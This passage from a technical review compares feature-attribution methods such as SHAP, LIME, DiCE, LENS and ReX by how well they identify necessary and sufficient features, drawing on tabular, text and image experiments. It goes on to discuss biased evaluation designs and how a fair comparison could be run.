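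The choice of method affects how fair the model appears. The complaints rank above race, gender and insurance status in LIME's average scores, but below the demographic and triage features in the DiCE counts. Someone who saw only LIME's ranking might conclude that demographic features had little effect, unless they also changed the values of those features and reran the model.

The necessity test revealed a clear fault in LIME's ranking. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactual examples as changing its first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third-ranked feature was the severity level the triage nurse assigned. In SHAP's ranking, the higher-ranked features were again more necessary.

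Sufficiency was again near zero. When the researchers requested eight examples per patient, DiCE found only 68% of that number, whether or not they froze a top-ranked feature. Freezing one feature still left 221 others to change, so this result was almost inevitable.

### Forward counterfactuals and drilling decisions

Researchers can avoid depending on a generator by changing a feature systematically and recording what the model does. In *Counterfactual Uncertainty for High Dimensional Tabular Dataset*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call the resulting inputs forward counterfactuals and give each an uncertainty score to help judge its validity. In *Explaining Explainers*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib proposed necessity and sufficiency scores for data with many features and few cases.

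The fullest application, in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025), is to models that predict whether drilling at a site will find oil or gas. The researchers dropped DiCE because it is slow with many features and may find too few usable examples when the data are sparse. They also ruled out LEWIS because it needs a causal graph.

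One way to measure a feature's necessity is to change only that feature, calculate the share of changes that alter the model's output, and average that share over many instances. Sufficiency can be measured by copying the feature's value from a reference case into cases that received the opposite output, then calculating the share that switch to the reference case's output.

Chowdhury and colleagues' sufficiency score measures whether a feature can bring the decision about in other cases, while the original score from Mothilal and colleagues measures whether freezing the feature prevents a decision from changing. If we give an income to each of the five kinds of applicant our lender refuses, three get the loan, so income has a sufficiency of 3/5. Collateral gets the loan only for the kind with an income and no security, so it scores 1/5. The original test gives both features 0 when we request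 one example. The new score is close to Pearl's probability of sufficiency, except that it also counts refused applicants who already have the feature.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained four classifiers on 35 features and tested the explanations of 101 cases. They expected a good ranking to put the most necessary and most sufficient feature first, with both scores falling at each lower rank. SHAP's rankings came close to this for sufficiency in all four models. With both SHAP and LIME, the second-ranked features scored higher on necessity than the first-ranked ones in two of the four models.

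Those two failures are hardly independent, because one model was a naive Bayes classifier and the other combined the three remaining models but gave naive Bayes five of the seven votes. The reversal may also come mostly from one pair of features. *A Counterfactual Analysis of Interpretations in High Dimensional DHI Data*, a set of slides by Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2023), reports a similar reversal, in which SHAP ranked one feature first in 71 cases and another second in 50. If the model depends more on the feature ranked second, that alone could put rank two ahead of rank one.

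The scoring method is also a problem because it relies on averages. For each case, the researchers take the feature that SHAP or LIME puts at a given rank and look up that feature's necessity averaged over many cases. They then average these values. This penalises an explanation for correctly ranking a feature first in the few cases where that feature is decisive. Checking whether the explanation of one decision is right requires the necessity score for that decision.

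It also seems too strict to expect one ranking to follow both necessity and sufficiency, because the two can conflict, as they do when 90% of our lender's applicants have an income. *Necessary or Sufficient?* measured how closely they agree for the features that language models cite. The average rank correlation between necessity and sufficiency was between 0.18 and 0.35 for advisor recommendation and between 0.38 and 0.87 for prompt monitoring. The order in which the models cited the features also matched the measured scores unevenly, with average correlations from 0.014 to 0.755. A low score on one property may therefore mean that an explanation tracks the other, so evaluators should state which property their test requires.

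### Attributions and counts on the same examples

Mothilal and colleagues used different reference inputs for SHAP and for the counts they compared it with, so we can't tell from their results whether a disagreement comes from the formula or the inputs. Albini and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using the same counterfactual examples for Counterfactual SHAP and the counts.

They trained boosted-tree models on Adult, on Lending Club, and on the FICO data that Bertossi and colleagues had used to compare RESP with SHAP. They used the 100 most similar people who received the opposite decision instead of running a generator. They then varied one part of the method at a time and measured how much the feature rankings changed, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical.

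| Alteration | Correlation between rankings before and after |
|---|---|
| Dividing one point among the changed features of each example | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Applying Counterfactual SHAP to the decision instead of the score | 0.89 (0.94 to 0.97 with maximally sparse examples) |
| Using maximally sparse examples for SHAP-based methods | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Using maximally sparse examples for counts | 0.03 to 0.77 |

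On these data, the choice of counterfactual examples mattered much more than the choice between explaining the score and explaining the decision. In the worst case, removing unnecessary changes from the examples produced a ranking by counts that had almost no resemblance to the original. The SHAP-based rankings changed less, which makes sense because they already give no credit to changed features that don't affect the decision.

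Albini and colleagues then scored the explanations on necessity, sufficiency, ease of changing the decision, and plausibility. Their necessity and sufficiency tests resemble those of Mothilal and colleagues, but change or freeze several top-ranked features together. To measure ease of changing the decision, they moved the top-ranked features in the most promising direction until the decision changed, and recorded how often this took a smaller change than following ordinary SHAP. To measure plausibility, they recorded how often the resulting input was closer to real people's data than the input produced by following ordinary SHAP.

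The SHAP-based methods performed similarly on all four measures, apart from a difference in plausibility on Lending Club. The counts varied much more, depending on whether the examples were maximally sparse. Albini and colleagues proved that counts from maximally sparse examples are a form of SHAP, but they warn against using counts from other examples to find out which features a model relies on.

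This makes the disagreement in German-Credit harder to interpret. DiCE's high counts for existing loans and dependants might reflect necessary features that LIME and SHAP missed, or they might come from changes that weren't needed to flip the decision. The published correlations don't show which explanation is right, but restoring each changed feature to its original value and rerunning the model would.

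## Testing sets of features in tables, text and images

Restoring features one at a time misses the combinations. At our lender, removing either security changes nothing, but removing both overturns the approval.

A ranking of single features can also point to the wrong set. In the earlier case where 90% of applicants have an income and half have each security, SHAP's top two features are the two securities. Fixing both keeps the approval with probability 0.9, the same as fixing collateral alone, whereas fixing income and collateral guarantees it. But the two securities are the better pair for overturning the approval, since redrawing both reverses the decision with probability 1/4, compared with 1/10 for income and collateral.

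The same conflict appears in real data. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* reports experiments on a random forest that predicts Californians' incomes from ten features with about 81% accuracy. For 100 people, the researchers searched for the best set of three features, which changed steadily as they moved the weight λ from necessity to sufficiency.

### Searching tables for sufficient sets

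Watson and colleagues search for sets directly with an algorithm called LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency). The user supplies the classifier, the cases to compare, a list of candidate sets, an order of preference among them, and a threshold such as 0.9. LENS estimates how often each set produces the decision in a sample of cases. It starts with the preferred sets, usually the smallest, and skips any set that contains one it has already accepted. To account for sampling error, LENS accepts a set only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that its true probability of producing the decision is below the threshold. It then reports the share of cases with that decision that the accepted sets together cover. With exact probabilities, LENS finds every minimal sufficient set and no other sets.

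Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on German credit data and on SpamAssassin emails, which they divided into parts such as the sender, the subject line and the last sentence. The credit classifier was a group of randomised decision trees with 71% accuracy. They describe the spam classifier as a group of trees in one place and as a neural network with 98.3% accuracy in another. For each instance and each k from 1 to 9, they took SHAP's top k features and the best set of k features that LENS could find. They copied the instance's values for each set into reference cases and recorded how often the classifier then gave those cases the same decision as the instance. They report that LENS scored higher at every k, averaged over 50 credit applicants and 25 emails. This can't be true for the credit data at k = 9, because those data have only nine features, so both methods must select all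 of them and tie.

LENS was almost certain to score at least as high as SHAP in this comparison, because SHAP's top k features are one of the sets LENS considers, and LENS picks the set that scores highest on the measure used for the comparison. Chance may also raise LENS's score. There are 126 ways to choose four features out of nine, and if the same reference cases are used both to choose a set and to score it, the chosen set's score will tend to be too high. The size of the gap is more informative than the fact that LENS scored higher, because it shows how much sufficiency a user gives up by taking the top features from a SHAP chart.

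Anchors, like LENS, searches for sufficient conditions. In a test on 100 credit applicants with a required probability of 0.9, Anchors fell short of that probability for 14% of applicants and LENS for none. But Watson and colleagues left the allowed risk of falling short, which is adjustable in Anchors, at its default of 0.1. They acknowledge that a stricter setting might give results comparable to theirs.

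LENS also helps to separate necessary changes from incidental ones, which DiCE's counterfactual examples mix together. For a 42-year-old government worker in the Adult-Income data, DiCE produced five examples with the opposite prediction, each changing his education and one to five other features. LENS found that changing only his education, or only his marital status, was enough to reverse the prediction.

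All of these scores depend on which cases the researchers compare with the instance. In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) varied this choice on three medical data sets. Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, adds up weighted features and applies a threshold. It classified between 76% and 97% of cases correctly, depending on the data set.

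They scored each feature's necessity and sufficiency much as Chowdhury and colleagues did for the drilling decisions, but used only cases near the instance being explained. They then ran SHAP, LIME and DiCE with different kinds of neighbouring cases and compared each resulting feature ranking with the necessity and sufficiency rankings. The table gives the average rank correlation between SHAP and necessity.

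| Data set | Features | Neighbours with the same decision | Neighbours with the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Cervical cancer | 24 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

(The corresponding figures for sufficiency are unreliable for diabetes, because most of that row repeats the figures for cervical cancer.)

SHAP did best with neighbours that had the opposite decision and differed from the instance in as few features as possible. With these neighbours, its correlation with sufficiency was about 30% higher than with its standard settings. DiCE did best with the same kind of neighbours, and LIME with equal numbers of neighbours from each class. The result for SHAP makes sense because comparing our lender's approved applicant with other approved applicants gave every feature zero credit.

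Pawar and colleagues also tested sets of up to four features with neighbouring ranks. SHAP's agreement with necessity fell slightly for pairs. Its agreement with sufficiency didn't improve for larger sets, while LIME's and DiCE's improved slightly. A linear model is an easy case for all three methods because its features can interact only through the threshold, so the results might be quite different for a neural network.

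### Regions instead of sets

Naming the features, such as "income" and "collateral", is enough to describe a set when each feature is either present or absent. With numerical features, the user also needs to know which values matter. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, therefore look for a region of inputs, such as a range of incomes and loan amounts, paired with a region of outputs, such as probabilities above 0.8. Ideally, inputs inside the region produce those outputs and inputs outside it do not. Our lender approves every applicant in the region "income and at least one security" and nobody outside it.

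Their method, SNRE, gives the region a curved boundary described by a quadratic formula and learns which features to include. The score is the probability that an input inside the region gives the target output, multiplied by the probability that an input outside it doesn't. The researchers explained small neural networks trained on four data sets, and compared SNRE with 11 methods that learn rules and six based on necessity and sufficiency, but not with SHAP. The table shows some of the scores on test data, where 1 is perfect.

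| Method | Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | Late loan payments | Phishing websites | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNRE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Best rule-learning method | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| LEWIS | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| LENS | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The low scores for LENS are weak evidence against it. LENS finds sets of features for one instance, so Chen and colleagues had to combine its results across instances and turn the chosen features into a region. They used a box, with a range around each feature's average value among cases with the target output. They tried several ways of building the box and chose its width on separate data. This made the comparison fairer to the rival methods, but in their test of different shapes on two data sets, boxes did worse than quadratic regions even when SNRE fitted both. A range around an average is also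 an odd way to summarise the mushroom data, whose features are categories such as odour and cap colour.

The comparison with the rule learners is closer, with a much smaller lead for SNRE on mushrooms and German credit. However, a region can score highly and still be a poor explanation. The set of all inputs that produce the target output scores 1 by definition, but it is as hard to understand as the classifier itself. SNRE's regions are simpler, but the method still needed 9,452 parameters for the phishing data, too many for a person to read as an explanation of why a website was blocked.

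### Replacing words

To test whether a word mattered, we have to replace or remove it. Watson and colleagues did this with a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87% accuracy. The network wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. The usual placeholder for an unknown word didn't work because the network treated it as positive, so they used the word "plate" instead. Replacing any one of "read", "forget" and "movie" with "plate" made the prediction negative, while keeping all three was enough for a positive one. A different neutral word might have given different sets of words.

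In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) use a language model to replace words in the text. Suppose a hate-speech classifier flags "I hate women". To measure the necessity of "women", they remove random sets of words that include it, have the language model fill the gaps, and record how often the flag disappears. To measure its sufficiency, they replace sets of the other words and record how often the flag remains. They divide the effect of each rewrite equally among the replaced words when measuring necessity, and among the kept words when measuring sufficiency.

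A good hate speech classifier should give "women" low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful, but fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. A single importance score couldn't express both requirements.

The language model had learned only from text that people had labelled neutral. Otherwise, it might complete a sentence about women with an insult. The classifier would then flag the insult, and "women" would wrongly look sufficient for the flag.

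Balkır and colleagues checked their necessity and sufficiency scores against a classifier's mistakes on other sentences. They calculated the scores on 120 openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences with known labels. If a group's name had high sufficiency in those sentences, they expected the classifier to flag harmless sentences such as "I love" followed by the name. If the name had low necessity, they expected it to flag abuse of other targets, as in "I really can't stand cauliflower." HateCheck had 90 sentences of the first kind and 192 of the second. They found that the two scores corresponded to these two kinds of false alarm. This is a better test than most because the mistakes come from sentences that weren't used to calculate the scores.

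### Keeping and removing pixels

A single pixel almost never decides how a network classifies a photograph, so tests on images have to use sets of pixels. Bharti and colleagues used the measures Δsuf and Δnec to train masks to select pixels that were sufficient, necessary or both. They compared these masks with four existing methods, including h-Shap, which is based on Shapley values, and Gradient SHAP, which approximates them quickly.

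One test used 20 brain scans in which a network had detected bleeding. The researchers turned each method's scores into sets by keeping the pixels above a threshold. At low thresholds, many existing methods produced smaller sufficient sets than the trained masks did. At higher thresholds, only the masks trained for sufficiency, alone or together with necessity, stayed sufficient. None of the existing methods produced necessary sets.

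The difference between sufficient and necessary sets could matter to a doctor. Each sufficient set covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them. One patient had bleeds in both frontal lobes, and the sufficient set included only those on the left. The necessary set covered both sides, because the network could detect bleeding from either side alone.

However, pixels can count as "necessary" in this experiment even if hiding them doesn't change the decision. Hiding all the bleeds lowered the patient's score to about 0.64, which is what the network outputs for an average scan. If the network reports bleeding whenever the score is above one half, it would still have reported bleeding in this patient. An existing method could therefore fail this test and still find pixels whose removal matters to the decision.

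The researchers also tested 100 photographs of smiling celebrities, using a network that recognised smiles with about 94% accuracy. Many existing methods again found sufficient sets but not necessary ones. The sufficient masks selected only the mouth. When the researchers removed the mouth and had an image generator fill the gap, the new faces still smiled. The necessary masks also covered the eyes and dimples. When the researchers removed all these areas, half of the generated faces no longer smiled.

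This shows that the image generator can infer a smile from the eyes and dimples, but not that the smile detector uses them. A detector that used only the mouth would give the same result, for the same reason that conditional Shapley values can assign credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) look for a minimal set of pixels that preserves the class when a fixed value covers the rest. Their tool, ReX, divides an image into four random rectangles and tries hiding every combination of them. It gives each rectangle a degree of responsibility, based on how many others must be hidden before hiding that one changes the class. ReX then subdivides the important rectangles and repeats the process. It averages the results over 20 random starting divisions, then reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the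 original class returns.

The researchers compared ReX with eight other tools, including Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP, on three networks and four sets of images. They revealed pixels in the order each tool ranked them until the network again produced the original class, and recorded the share of the image revealed. They also calculated an insertion score, which is high if confidence rises quickly as the top-ranked pixels appear, and a deletion score, which is low if confidence falls quickly as those pixels are removed. Both scores are relative to the network's confidence on the full image, so the insertion score can exceed 1. The table gives averages for the ImageNet photographs and two of the networks.

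| Tool | ResNet50: share of image | Insertion | Deletion | ViT: share of image | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 | 16.9% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 | 22.5% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 38.7% | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 54.8% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

ReX found the smallest sets in all twelve combinations of network and image collection. With the ViT network, however, LIME scored higher than ReX on insertion for all four collections. Gradient SHAP had the lowest deletion score in eleven of the twelve combinations.

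Chockler and colleagues don't accept deletion as a measure of quality. Their example is a photograph of a starfish with four separate sets of pixels, each enough on its own for the label "starfish". ReX finds all four, so the label disappears only after many pixels have been deleted in ReX's order. This gives ReX a poor deletion score of 0.32, despite an insertion score of 0.97.

The example shows that a high deletion score doesn't always mean a bad explanation, but deletion is still meaningful. To remove the label, deletion must damage every sufficient set, just as every contrastive explanation must share a feature with every abductive one. A user who wants to know what the label depended on needs a deletion order that does this quickly, and ReX's order is designed for something else. Gradient SHAP's order may do this better, or its scattered pixels may leave the image so speckled that the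 network stops recognising anything. The deletion score can't distinguish these two possibilities.

The result for Kernel SHAP is probably weak evidence about Shapley values themselves. Its insertion and deletion scores are almost equal, so its top-ranked pixels supported the label about as well as its bottom-ranked ones, as they would in a random order. All the tools ran with their default settings, and Kernel SHAP estimates its values from a sample of coalitions. With tens of thousands of pixels, a small sample could easily produce a mostly random ranking. Chockler and colleagues suggest that the method is not a natural fit for explaining images. That may be true in practice, but exact Shapley values could still rank the pixels well.

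### Tests that reward their own method

Sarpong and Commey describe an especially clear case of a circular test. Some researchers judge an attribution by whether its credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Methods that satisfy the efficiency axiom pass this test automatically, and the others are penalised for lacking a property they were not designed to have.

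Several of the comparisons above have a milder form of this problem. LENS chooses sets by their sufficiency and scores best on sufficiency. The masks in the brain-scan experiment minimise Δnec and are the only ones with a low Δnec. ReX stops as soon as the original class returns, and it needs the smallest set to reach that point. SHAP would have a similar advantage if the test measured how closely credits matched the average effect of adding a feature in a random order.

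Such a win still shows that the search worked, which is not trivial for an image. It can also reveal a need that existing tools don't meet, such as finding a set that covers every bleed in a scan. But it can't show that a method gives better explanations in general.

Tuning can have the same effect as design. Pawar and colleagues generated 200 counterfactual examples per instance for DiCE because this number gave the best agreement with the necessity and sufficiency scores in trials. When testing sets of features, they also used each method's best neighbourhood from the single-feature results. DiCE's agreement might therefore be lower on new data.

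Two widely used measures avoid favouring a particular method so directly. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when we remove the top-ranked features. Sufficiency, in this sense, is the fall when we keep only those features, so a lower value is better. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both to the top 10% to 50% of words or word fragments, as ranked by LIME and Kernel SHAP. *CID* also uses both and reports that its own counterfactual-based ranking was the most faithful. Because both measures track confidence instead of the decision, a feature can score well without being able to change the outcome.

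### Inputs the model was not trained on

Even if the measure favours no method, removing features can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with half its words missing or a photograph with 97% of its pixels covered. If the prediction changes, we can't tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused it.

Chockler and colleagues defend covering pixels on the grounds that objects in real photographs often hide other objects, and that covering one part of an image doesn't change the rest. To test this, they added black patches to ImageNet photographs in places where the patches didn't change the class. With ResNet50, about 97% of the pixels ReX chose lay outside the patches, compared with 92% for Kernel SHAP and 85% for Gradient SHAP. This supports the claim that networks can classify partly hidden objects, but it doesn't show how they behave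 when only 3% of the image is visible, as in ReX's explanations.

Realistic replacements, the most obvious remedy, can put back what the test removed. Balkır and colleagues first tried BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, but it kept producing the same few common ones. They cite research in which BERT predicted the original word about half the time. A predictable word then looks unimportant even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Their final version produces more varied text of one to seven words or word fragments, but its scores still depend on which replacements the language model is likely to generate.

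Another remedy is to remove features only partly. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) includes "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly zero some of the numbers that represent each word. The sufficiency test keeps more of these numbers for words with higher importance scores. Partial removal is less abrupt, but a word with a third of its numbers missing still isn't a normal input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead aims to correct for the bias that missing features introduce.

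Researchers can also retrain the model without the features they want to test, so that inputs lacking those features resemble its training data. But this tests a different model. If collateral and a guarantor carry the same information, a retrained lending model could learn to rely on whichever remains, even if the original relied entirely on the one removed.

The right choice among these remedies depends on the purpose. Someone auditing the program itself can reasonably use unusual combinations, but someone asking how it treats real applicants needs realistic ones.

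### What a neutral comparison would need

A fair test of SHAP against a method that searches for sets should have both choose a set of the same size, using the same reference cases and a similar amount of computing time. SHAP should explain the decision rather than the score, and should have enough samples for its ranking to be stable. The researchers should then score the sets on reference cases that neither method has seen, so that a set gains no advantage from happening to suit the cases used to choose it.

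Researchers should report sufficiency and necessity separately. In the example that opened this section, SHAP's top two features lose on sufficiency but win on necessity, so reporting only one measure would determine which method appeared better. If possible, researchers should also repeat the test with more than one way of replacing features to check whether the same method still wins.

The scores should also be compared with those of a random set, which shows how easy the task is, and those of the best possible set, where the researchers can find it, which shows how much room there was for improvement. *Necessary or Sufficient?* partly does this by comparing the first two or three features that a language model cites with the same number of uncited ones. However, it picks the uncited features with the highest individual scores, which may not form the strongest set. At our lender, this method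 could miss two securities that matter only together.

The most convincing test would use a measure that none of the methods optimises. Researchers could build a classifier whose rule they know, or plant a watermark that the classifier is sure to use, and check which explanations reveal the rule or watermark. They could also follow the hate-speech experiment and use each explanation to predict the classifier's mistakes on new cases. These tests could compare SHAP and the set-based methods fairly, because a method would not score better merely for adding up credits or finding small sets.
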